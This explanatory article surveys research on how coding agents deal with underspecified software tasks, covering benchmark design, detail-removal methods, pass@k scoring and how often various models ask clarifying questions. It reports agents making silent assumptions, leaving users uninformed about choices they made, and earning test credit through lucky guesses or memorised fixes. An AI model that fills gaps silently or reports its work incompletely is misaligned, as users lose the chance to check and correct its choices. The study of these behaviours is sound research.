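# Coding agents and underspecified tasks: noticing missing details, asking, or assuming

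## What an underspecified software task is and how an agent can respond

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. A person describes the task in ordinary language, often in a sentence or two. The task is underspecified if this description lacks information the agent needs to produce the result the person wants.

Underspecified requests are common in paid work. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that jobs on the freelance site Upwork typically begin with critical requirements unstated. They built a test from 100 such jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The clients supplied the missing requirements in later conversation with the freelancer. In jobs where requirements emerged after the initial request, on average 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Researchers now test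 whether coding agents obtain this kind of missing information, usually by removing details from a complete task and observing what the agent does.

### From request to finished code

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt with standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call (a shell for running commands, a planner, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request. The model returns either a tool call or a message to the user. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds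 of these rounds.

The loop stops when the model writes a message without calling a tool. That message usually reports finished work, but it can also ask the user a question, and the agent then waits for a reply. Some harnesses have a separate tool for asking the user questions, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Nothing in this loop checks whether the request was complete, so the model has to spot any missing details. The Codex prompt does include instructions on when to ask the user's permission to run a command, but a user can approve a command without specifying what it should produce.

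### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory

Suppose a user asks an agent to "add an export of customer records" to a company's web application. The user does not say whether to include deactivated customers, which time zone to use for dates, or whether the export may overwrite existing files. The agent can write code that runs even if it doesn't know any of this, so no error message will reveal the missing details.

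*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as missing information that would prevent an expert from creating a successful solution. So a request can leave out many details and still be complete enough for an expert. For example, an engineer doesn't need to be told that a spreadsheet export should have column headings.

Whether a detail is missing also depends on what the requester had in mind, because a shorter request is sometimes a different request. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the age range, this becomes "Find me all users", which is still a complete task, and an agent that lists everyone has done as told. They filter such cases out of their test. The deactivated customers in the export are close to this case, since "customer records" with no qualifier could be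 an instruction to export everyone. The detail still counts as missing because many companies would not mean to include deactivated customers.

An ambiguous request includes the detail, but its wording has several possible readings. If the user had asked for "recent customers", that could mean people who signed up recently or people who bought something recently, and either reading would give a complete answer. In a contradiction, two requirements cannot both be met. For example, the user wants every field in the file, but a privacy note in the repository (the project's folder of code and its history) forbids exporting email addresses.

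Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted all of these in 300 tasks, half of them software engineering and half database queries. They call a defect a blocker if the agent must resolve it to pass. Of their 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as the value a parser should fall back on when it fails. Another 36% are ambiguous requests. In one task, part of a version string must be handled "appropriately", which could mean stripping it, normalising it or passing it to other code. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a requirement that gives administrators a special privilege that guidance elsewhere denies them.

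The categories are less distinct than the percentages make them look. Trinh and colleagues classify as ambiguous a task in which one requirement is that updates to a default country must change the display and another is to ignore most such updates, which looks a lot like a contradiction. The distinction is still useful because an agent can notice each kind of defect at a different stage. A vague word is visible in the request, a contradiction becomes apparent once the agent has read both statements, and a missing detail may go unnoticed until the agent reaches the line of code that needs a value.

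Missing details also differ in subject, and Pu and colleagues sort them into goals (what to deliver, and what counts as done), constraints (thresholds, filters, rules), inputs (which file or database) and context (local jargon and habits). The three gaps in the export are all constraints. The request also leaves a goal open, because the user never names a file format. It leaves out some context too if "deactivated" covers both people who closed their accounts and people the company banned.

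### Finding the detail, asking for it, or assuming it

When a task leaves out a detail, an agent can look for it in the code or the surrounding environment, ask the user, or pick a value and carry on.

An agent can often find missing details by exploring the codebase, which takes none of the user's time. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish navigational details, meaning which files need changing, from informational ones, meaning what the software should do. An agent can find navigational details in the codebase, so asking the user about them is mostly unnecessary. In their test, a second language model played the user, answering questions with access to the full task description. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about what they could not find there. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, including about things they could have learned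 from the code.

An agent can usually work out which time zone to use in the customer export by reading the existing code. The database probably stores dates in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but if the application already has an invoice export that converts them to head-office time, the agent can follow that convention. The user is unlikely to want different time zones in the two files, but might if, for example, the customer file is going into another system that accepts only UTC.

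Searching the codebase helps less in deciding whether an export should include deactivated customers. The agent may find a column recording when each account closed, a customer list on screen that hides closed accounts and a finance report that includes them. The right choice depends on what the export is for, since a mailing list should leave these customers out but an auditor would want them included. Only the user knows the purpose, unless it is written down in a ticket.

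To decide whether to overwrite an earlier export, the agent can check the export folder for existing files. It may also find a nightly job that reads a file with a fixed name, which would be a reason to keep reusing that name. But it cannot see that a colleague spent an afternoon correcting last week's file by hand. A wrong guess here is also worse than a wrong guess about time zones, because the user can rerun an export but may not get the old file back. A careful agent could avoid this by writing a new file with the date in its name, which would still be a guess about what the user wants but would do less harm if wrong.

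Asking works only if the user can answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user would not know, while the Claude models asked about behaviour and concrete failures. For the export, anyone in the company's sales office could say whether the file should include customers who have closed their accounts, but they would not know which database column the query should filter on.

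The remaining option is to assume, and the agent can report what it assumed: "I added the export. It leaves out deactivated customers, shows dates in UTC and writes a new file each time." A user who wanted the deactivated customers sees the problem in seconds. If the agent writes only "I added the customer export", those assumptions are silent. A silent assumption is a value or interpretation that the agent picks for a missing detail without telling the user. It may be correct, but the user has no prompt to check it, and a file with 4,000 rows looks much the same whether or not another 600 belong in it. A comment deep in the code is a borderline case because it records the assumption, but a user who reads only the closing message won't see it.

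Studies of other kinds of agent make the same distinctions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that write research reports, sorts their responses into those that asked, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The last group combines agents that missed the gap with agents that noticed it but didn't mention it, because the finished answer looks the same in both cases.

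Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. GPT and Claude models, except for the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. In one example, a user who relies on public transport books a room based on a travel plan, then finds that the plan assumed a car. None of the tasks involved software work, so the ranking of models may not carry over to coding. But the results suggest that models differ in their tendency to report assumptions, and that this is separate from whether they ask questions.

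### How the SWE-bench family grades an agent's work

Many evaluations of agents on underspecified tasks build on a family of existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The original, SWE-bench, appeared in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that someone filed on the code-hosting site GitHub and a developer later resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests used to score its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, while others pass both before and after and are there to catch damage to unrelated features. The agent's code has to pass all of them.

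SWE-bench Verified is a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024, after 93 software developers had screened 1,699 of the original problems. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Those figures lean high because three people reviewed each problem, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to flag it. Even so, a large share of the original benchmark's tasks were unintentionally underspecified.

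*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has longer tasks. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. To supply missing details in advance, human writers added a list of requirements to each problem and, where the tests depend on particular function or class names, a description of those names. Without these additions, the share of problems GPT-5 solved fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's share fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

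They attribute that fall to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had argued for grading code with tests because many different programs can do the same job, and comparison with one reference answer would miss most of them. This works when the description specifies what the code should do. When it leaves a detail open, the tests still require one choice, normally the original developer's, and fail reasonable code based on a different guess.

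One SWE-bench issue reports that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores a setting called "copy". An agent might well make the setting work, but the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

An agent can fail a hidden test over a detail that doesn't matter to the user or over one that does. Suppose a test for the customer export looks for a function named "export_customers" and the agent has named its function "customer_export". The user has lost nothing. But if the test counts rows and the agent has left out deactivated customers whom the user wanted, the wrong guess has spoiled the result, and a question would have prevented it. Both count as failures, and a pass doesn't show how the agent got the right answer, either. Trinh and colleagues complain that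 an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asked. An agent that remembers the published fix from its training also gets that score.

Screening has not eliminated accidental gaps. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 Verified problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. By then the best models' score on the public part of Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks at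 about 30%. If a study treats the original problems as its complete tasks, an agent that asks a question about one of them may have found a real gap.

The usual score on these benchmarks is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes the tests. Several studies of underspecified tasks report pass@3, which counts a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues give a general formula for k attempts. Run the agent n times on a task, count the c runs that pass, and compute

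pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn from the n all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. If 2 of 10 runs pass, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, while pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

On an underspecified task, pass@3 can reward guessing. If each of the three open details in the export has two plausible values, eight different exports fit the request. An agent that picked among them at random would match the user's wishes one time in eight, but over three independent attempts it would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once. Real agents probably do not guess at random. An agent that chooses the same defaults every time gains nothing from extra attempts, so how much pass@3 inflates an agent's score depends on how much its guesses vary from run to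 run.

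## How studies remove details from tasks

To measure how much a missing detail hurts an agent's performance, researchers need a complete and an incomplete version of the same task, with one set of tests to grade both. Vague requests from real projects rarely have a complete version, which is why Vijayvargiya and colleagues left naturally vague issues out of Ambig-SWE. Most studies instead remove details from complete benchmark tasks.

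### Shortening a whole issue

Ambig-SWE uses all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat as complete because human reviewers had screened them. They asked GPT-4o to summarize each issue so that a coding agent could understand the general problem but not solve it. On average, about 18% of the words in an issue reappear in its summary. The summaries leave out code snippets and error messages that real vague issues often include.

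One summary describes a method that "fails with Python 3 byte input" but omits the method's name, Header.fromstring, which was in the original issue. An agent that gets only the summary has to search the repository for the faulty method or ask the user.

The agents work in three settings, and the same hidden tests check their code in each. In the Full setting, the agent gets the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, but cannot ask questions. In the Hidden setting, it gets only the summary, and its instructions don't mention asking questions. In the Interaction setting, it gets the summary and can question a simulated user. The difference in test results between Full and Hidden shows how much performance the agent loses without the missing details, and the difference between Hidden and Interaction shows how much of that loss it recovers by asking.

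For this comparison, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a prompt that tells the agent the user has hidden details, requires it to ask about them and allows at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions anyway, so they added an opening phase in which it could only ask questions. The Interaction setting therefore tests how well an agent uses answers, not whether it would notice a gap without being told. They tested that in a separate experiment where questions were optional.

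### What the simulated user knows

GPT-4o also plays the user, in the role of the person who reported the issue. Its prompt contains the full issue, the developers' discussion and the paths of the files that need changing. It must answer any question directly related to this material, keep its replies short and stay in character. It must reply "I don't have that information" if a question is unrelated or if GPT-4o is unsure, a rule meant to stop it from inventing requirements.

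When Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method failed on byte input, the simulated user named Header.fromstring. When it asked for an example of a failing input, the simulated user replied that it had no specific one, but that the input should contain the full header data as bytes. On a different issue, Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds and got the standard refusal. The question was sensible, but the reporter had never written down an answer, and the simulated user couldn't go and check as a real user could have.

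Unlike a typical reporter, the simulated user has the file paths. The agent never receives these in the Full setting but can get them by asking in the Interaction setting, so the Full score is not a strict upper limit on the Interaction score. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report these cases separately. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file paths on 9% of the issues and Deepseek-v2 on 31%. Sonnet solved 60% of the issues for which it had the paths and 38% of the others, though the two groups may differ in difficulty.

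### Removing one detail at a time

A summary removes many details at once, so a failure can't be traced to any one of them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details more selectively from the same 500 issues. They defined six categories of information, including error messages, expected behaviour and the steps that reproduce a bug. GPT-5 labelled the categories present in each issue and wrote three new versions, each omitting a random selection of them. The researchers checked 50 of the 1,500 rewrites by hand. In a sample of 700, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% on the original issues to 23.7% on the rewrites. Because the researchers knew what each rewrite lacked, they could estimate how much each category contributed. Error information had the highest estimate, but the margins of error overlap too much to be confident of the order.

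LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, removes details as small as a single filename or threshold. They first selected tasks that agents can do when nothing is missing, so that a later failure is more likely to come from the removal. From 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems, they kept the 417 with at least three tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it. They then narrowed these to 100 that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once in three attempts. The other tasks come from MCP-Atlas, where agents use a range of external tools, and TheAgentCompany, where they do office and programming work in a simulated software company.

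A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then reads each complete prompt and marks its segments, short stretches of text that each hold one removable piece of information. The model can also receive a record of a successful run that shows which details the agent used. It assigns each segment to one of four dimensions, which Pu and colleagues drew up after examining how agents failed on 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany.

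| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a gap | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The deliverable and what counts as success | "Launch the campaign." | How will the user measure success? |
| Constraint | Thresholds, filters, methods, deadlines | "List top customers." | Top by revenue or by number of orders? |
| Input | Files, data sources, tools, versions | "Run analysis on the customer table." | In which database? |
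| Context | Jargon, business rules, conventions | "Send the report to the team." | Which team? |

The model also gives each segment two marks, each of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is 1 if a wrong value would make the task fail, 0.5 if it would make the result worse and 0 if the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability is 1 if the value is obvious, 0.5 if the agent could find it by looking around and 0 if someone has to tell it. Together they give a priority for removal:

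priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one payroll task, the name of the attendance file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could find the file by listing the folder. The name of a new file that the agent has to create would get 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent couldn't learn it from any existing file. A value that any agent could guess gets 0, no matter how much the task depends on it. The ranking is coarse, because the product can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

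Next, the model removes one or two segments using one of three strategies, which Pu and colleagues call delete, vaguify and genericize. In one spreadsheet task, the agent has to colour the header cells sky blue, for which the prompt gives the exact colour code, and centre all values horizontally. After deletion, the agent still has to change the header colour, but the prompt doesn't include the new colour. Vaguify replaces the colour with "a specific shade of blue", and genericize replaces it with "an appropriate color". Deleting the detail about centring leaves "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which an attentive reader would probably recognise as incomplete.

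One Genericize example in the code that Pu and colleagues released is less clear-cut. It changes "Save to report.xlsx" to "Save to output.xlsx". The new instruction is complete but has the wrong filename, and the agent has no reason to question it.

Removing a second segment makes the tasks harder. The experiment used only MCP-Atlas tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved in their complete form. Without the option to ask questions, the model's pass@3 was 60.5% with one segment removed and 38.7% with two.

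### Sorting the variants by trial

The priority score is only a model's estimate from reading the prompt, and it can be wrong. The agent may recover the missing detail from the code or from general knowledge, so that removing it does no harm. The shortened prompt may also be a different but valid task, as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 became a request for all users. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 3,651 altered descriptions of programming problems and, as its title indicates, found that some omissions even led to better code.

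Pu and colleagues therefore run an agent several times on each variant, normally three. They record how many runs succeed and the terminal state of each run, meaning the list of checkpoints it passed and failed. For SWE-Bench Pro, the checkpoints are the tests that a correct fix turns from failing to passing. The results sort the variants into four classes:

- Outcome-critical: every run fails, and the terminal states differ.
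- Divergent: some runs succeed and others fail.
- Benign: every run succeeds without the detail.
- New task: every run fails in the same terminal state, and a judge model decides that the agent has completed the shortened request as written.

The results in this customer export example are invented. Suppose the complete request is: "Add a CSV export of customer records. Include accounts closed in the past two years but leave out older ones. Show dates in head-office time." Test 1 checks that an account closed 18 months ago is included, test 2 checks that one closed three years ago is left out, and test 3 checks that dates are in head-office time. In the table, 1 means a run passed the test and 0 means it failed.

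| Change to the request | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Include closed accounts but leave out old ones" | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | Outcome-critical |
| No sentence about dates | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | Divergent |
| No mention of CSV | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Benign |
| No sentence about closed accounts | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | New task, if the judge agrees |

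In the first variant, the agent counts an account as old after one year in two runs and after five years in the other, so the rows are wrong in all three. In the second, the agent copies the time zone from the existing invoice export in two runs and leaves the dates in UTC in the other. When the task omits the word "CSV", the agent still produces a CSV file in every run because the application's other exports use that format.

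In the last variant, all three runs export every customer. The judge model is given the shortened request and the agent's final responses, and is told not to assume anything the request leaves unstated. Because the request now says only "customer records", the judge would probably accept an export of everyone, and the pipeline would discard the variant. But the company may have wanted the old accounts left out. The filter is needed, but it can throw out real gaps when every run makes the same wrong assumption.

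The classes also depend on how finely the tests divide the work. If a single test compared all the rows, the one-year and five-year exports in the first variant would have the same terminal state. Under the LHAW paper's definitions, such a variant fits two classes: outcome-critical, which requires only zero successes, and new task, which requires zero successes and a single terminal state. The four classes above follow the table in the released code, which requires differing terminal states for outcome-critical. If a variant has one terminal state but the judge decides it is not a new task, neither the table nor the definitions clearly classify it, but it presumably remains outcome-critical.

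Pu and colleagues made 233 variants by deleting details from TheAgentCompany's tasks, and they needed trials to tell which variants were good test cases. In those trials, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. So in 37% of cases, removing a detail did not produce the intended consistent failure, even though the priority score had helped to choose which details to remove.

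But with only three runs, an agent that has a 30% chance of success on each will fail all three about a third of the time, and the variant will then count as outcome-critical. An agent may also fail because the task is hard. The five models' pass@3 was only 45% to 63% on the original versions of the 40 outcome-critical variants from TheAgentCompany, so some of the failures would have happened even with the details included.

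A variant's class also depends on the agent. GPT-5.2 passed none of the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro when it couldn't ask, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a pass@3 of 45% on them. Sonnet could evidently find or guess many of the missing details.

The 285 released variants were selected to give each benchmark a particular mix of classes. Half of the MCP-Atlas variants are outcome-critical, compared with 31% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants. A larger drop in the pass rate on MCP-Atlas is therefore partly a result of the selection, and doesn't show that agents are worse at handling missing details on that benchmark.

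### Vague wording and outright deletion

Pu and colleagues compared their three removal strategies on TheAgentCompany's tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash as the agent. Pass@3 was 29.6% after deletion, 27.5% after genericizing and 19.2% after vague wording. Vague wording also produced the most outcome-critical variants, 173 against 146 for deletion, and the fewest benign ones. This is surprising, because a vague phrase like "a specific shade of blue" gives the agent more information than no mention of colour.

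Their explanation is that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while an outright gap may alert them and prompt a question. But the trials that classify variants run before the pipeline adds the simulated user, so questions are unlikely to explain the difference in scores. An agent that notices a gap might search the environment more thoroughly, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also covers only one model on one benchmark, and all the released variants use deletion.

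Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *AM-Bench*. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote an ambiguous version and a version with missing information along each of three dimensions (goal, context and constraint). Their context dimension includes data sources, which LHAW counts as inputs. They ran five models in four harnesses, totaling 20,160 runs. Agents given complete information succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

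| What was unclear | Success, ambiguous | Success, missing | Runs with a question, ambiguous | Runs with a question, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraint | 33.7% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that stopped to ask usually left the task unfinished and failed. This especially lowered success on the missing-goal versions, where agents asked most often. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average on the complete task. With this adjustment, success with a missing goal rises to 36.6%, compared with 31.6% for an ambiguous goal. Success is still lower when context or constraints are missing than when they are ambiguous. The estimate is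 generous because it assumes that one question gets the agent all the information it lacked.

The question rates support part of Pu and colleagues' explanation. Agents were more than twice as likely to ask when the goal was missing as when it was vague, so a missing goal seems easier to notice. For constraints, the two rates hardly differed.

The 0% for missing constraints partly reflects how Huang and colleagues wrote those versions. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request forbids opening certain protected files. The other version drops this ban and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the files does what the request suggests but still fails the check.

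### What a test score can establish

Because Ambig-SWE runs the same issues in every setting, it directly measures how much the missing information matters overall. It can't show which detail an agent needed on a particular issue, and it did not use trials to confirm that each summary was unsolvable. LHAW can link a failure to one or two known segments, and its trials show whether at least one agent had trouble without them.

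When LHAW gives agents the option to ask, it also tells them in the system prompt that an automatic grader will look for exact answers and that the task "may be missing critical information". How often they ask is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would ask without such a warning.

In both designs, a lucky guess gets the same test score as an informed answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that correct assumptions may inflate Qwen 3 Coder's score in Ambig-SWE's Hidden setting. On an issue about interpreting two-digit years, for example, the model drew on its memory of internet and programming standards, assumed that the existing cutoff of 70 was the problem, and wrote a fix that passed.

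Recording an agent's questions as well as its test results can help separate guesses from informed answers. Pu and colleagues report the share of runs in which an agent asks, alongside its pass@3. Trinh and colleagues try to keep guesses from succeeding by using human-written blockers and keeping only tasks that reference models pass at most 5% of the time without answers. Li and colleagues quiz the agent on the client's requirements in a run separate from the coding.

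Studies of shorter programming problems can define the right question more precisely. *ClarEval* (2026) applies three methods of adding ambiguity to each of 750 problems, producing 2,250 variants. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) instead has annotators edit complete problems, write one key question and one correct answer for every gap, and check each other's work. Researchers can then score whether a model asked about the right thing, but the problems don't involve exploring a large codebase, where an agent might find the answer itself.

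*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) makes a more basic objection to hidden tests, that they settle in advance the decision the agent was supposed to raise with a person. It proposes instead writing two reference programs that resolve the gap in different, defensible ways. Running code against both shows whether there was a choice to make, without marking either option as wrong. This method suits a study of whether agents report their decisions. It can't establish whether the user would have been happy with the result, because that requires someone to specify what the user wanted.

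## Whether agents notice details missing from the task description

A failed test can show that an agent lacked a detail, but not whether the agent knew something was missing. To find out, researchers can give an agent a mix of complete and incomplete tasks, let it ask the user questions, and record when it does. A relevant question about an incomplete task shows that the agent noticed a gap. Silence is harder to interpret, because the agent may have noticed a gap and decided not to ask.

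### Complete and shortened issues in random order

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran this experiment with the 500 issues in Ambig-SWE. For each issue, the agent received either the original text or GPT-4o's summary, chosen at random. The instructions always allowed questions but encouraged them to different degrees. The neutral version told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate version told it to check for missing information before starting, and to skip questions only when it was sure it had everything. The strong version added that success depends on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities can matter. An agent counted as asking if it questioned the user within its first three turns.

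Each cell below gives accuracy, missed-question rate and needless-question rate, in that order. Accuracy is the share of all issues on which the agent correctly chooses whether to ask. The missed-question rate is the share of shortened issues on which it asks nothing, and the needless-question rate is the share of complete issues on which it asks a question.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
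|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74%, 44%, 8% | 74%, 42%, 10% | 89%, 18%, 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60%, 81%, 0% | 84%, 9%, 24% | 76%, 10%, 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54%, 97%, 0% | 57%, 90%, 2% | 63%, 66%, 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69%, 31%, 30% | 57%, 83%, 8% | 51%, 94%, 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48%, 57%, 46% | 47%, 9%, 95% | 52%, 6%, 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 100%, 0% | 50%, 100%, 0% |

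An agent that ignores the issue when deciding whether to ask would have an accuracy of about 50%. If it asks with the same probability q on every issue, it is right on a share q of the shortened issues and a share 1 − q of the complete ones. Each kind makes up about half of the issues, so its accuracy is about (q + 1 − q)/2 = 1/2. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so its q was 0. With strong encouragement to ask, Llama 3.1 asked questions on about 94% of the shortened issues and 93% of the complete ones. Neither agent was responding to what the issue contained, although a user would find them very different to work with.

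Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model for which strong encouragement to ask questions reduced both kinds of error: failing to ask when details were missing and asking when the issue was complete. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the moderate wording cut the rate of missed questions from 81% to 9%, but the model also asked questions on about a quarter of the complete issues. Deepseek-v2 asked less often when the instructions encouraged it more. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. Without instructions about asking questions, all six models almost never asked.

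Even the 89% comes from an easy comparison, because the summaries are so much shorter than the original issues that an agent could do well by reacting to length alone. The result is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 would notice one missing threshold in an otherwise detailed request.

The three-turn limit may also make some agents look worse than they were. An agent that reads the code for ten turns and then asks a good question is counted as not asking, and both Sonnet models tended to explore before asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. But the limit excludes gaps that become visible only during the work, which HiL-Bench was built to test.

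These six models came out between mid-2024 and mid-2025, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the experiment is still one of the few on repository tasks that measure both missed and unnecessary questions.

### Asking rates on SWE-Bench Pro

Pu and colleagues tested somewhat later models on SWE-Bench Pro tasks from which they had deleted one or two details. Each model attempted each of 100 variants three times without being able to ask questions, and three more times with a tool for questioning a simulated user.

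| Model | Pass@3, original tasks | Pass@3, detail missing, no questions | Pass@3, detail missing, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2's 22-point gain came entirely from the 31 outcome-critical variants. The model passed none of these without asking and 22 with the tool, and it passed all 69 other variants both times. A variant counts as outcome-critical when every run fails, and this split is so clean that Pu and colleagues may well have used GPT-5.2's own runs to sort the variants. If they did, some of the gain did not come from asking questions, because an agent that failed three times partly through bad luck will sometimes pass when it tries again. The 22 points would then overstate the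 benefit of asking, though probably not by enough to erase it.

Gemini 3 Flash's results suggest how noisy the scores are. Its pass@3 rose by nine points on the divergent variants and fell by eight on the benign ones, even though it never used the tool and so had no answers from the user that could explain the changes. With this much noise, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lack of gain and Gemini 3 Pro's four-point gain are both consistent with a small benefit or none.

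These models ask much more often in other kinds of work than in coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas and 79% on TheAgentCompany, compared with 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 50%, 32% and 0%. A codebase gives an agent more places to look for an answer, which could justify some of the difference, but not all of it, since Gemini 3 Flash failed more than a quarter of the coding variants in every attempt.

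GPT-5.2's 81% also doesn't show that it detects missing details well, because the figure covers only incomplete tasks and can't be compared with a rate of needless questions. On TheAgentCompany's tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and in 58% of runs on benign ones, where agents reliably managed without the missing detail. It seems to ask largely by default, though somewhat more often when the detail matters.

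### When the agent passes without asking

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all 35 benign variants without needing an answer from the user. Ambig-SWE's detection experiment always counts silence on an incomplete task as an error, whereas pass@3 counts it as an error only if all three attempts fail.

The argument for pass@3 is that the user got working code without being interrupted. If the agent found the missing detail in the repository, a question would have wasted the user's time.

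Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent can get credit for a lucky guess that may be wrong for the next user. It is also more lenient than real use, where the agent normally gets one attempt. When details were missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@3 fell by 17 points, but the average share of a task's bug-fix tests that it passed fell by 24 points, from 87.6% to 63.2%.

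An agent's silence about a missing detail is better judged by what the agent knew when it made its choice. Silence is fine if the code or a document had already settled the matter. It is a mistake if the agent chose among several plausible options that would lead to different results, even if it chose correctly. Judging this requires reading the record of the run, because pass rates and asking rates don't show what the agent knew.

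Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes failed to ask when it should have. With the tool, it passed only about one of the 17 outcome-critical variants it had failed without it, although GPT-5.2's gain on the same set shows that useful answers were available.

### Short programming problems

Tests on self-contained problems, where the agent writes a single function or program, can specify exactly which question the agent should have asked. An early example is HumanEvalComm, a set of 164 hand-edited problems. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading code models wrote code without asking in more than 63% of HumanEvalComm's ambiguous cases.

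One of its descriptions breaks off after saying that the function should return True "if there are two distinct elements in the list that". Despite this obvious gap, DeepSeek Coder wrote a function that returns True if any number appears twice. This also doesn't fit the remaining text, which calls for two distinct elements.

*ClarEval* tests eleven agents on problems that lack a goal, lack a constraint, or use a vague term in place of a precise one. For example, "Sort the list of dictionaries" becomes "Organize the list of items". GPT-4o's pass rate was 89% with the missing information and 9% without it.

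The main score is key question coverage, the share of the necessary questions that an agent asks. In their first reply, all eleven agents scored between 0.77 and 0.87, with GPT-5-Coder highest. Every agent scored lower over a whole conversation, even though it had more chances to ask. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest there with 0.75, and the coding tool Aider, running GPT-5, scored lowest with 0.38.

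The high first-reply scores in *ClarEval* show that agents can work out what to ask when they are told to ask. *ClarEval* treats the scores as a sign that detection is largely solved for standard tasks, but they don't establish that. The system prompt tells agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess, and the test contains no complete problems, so an agent that asked questions about everything would not score any lower.

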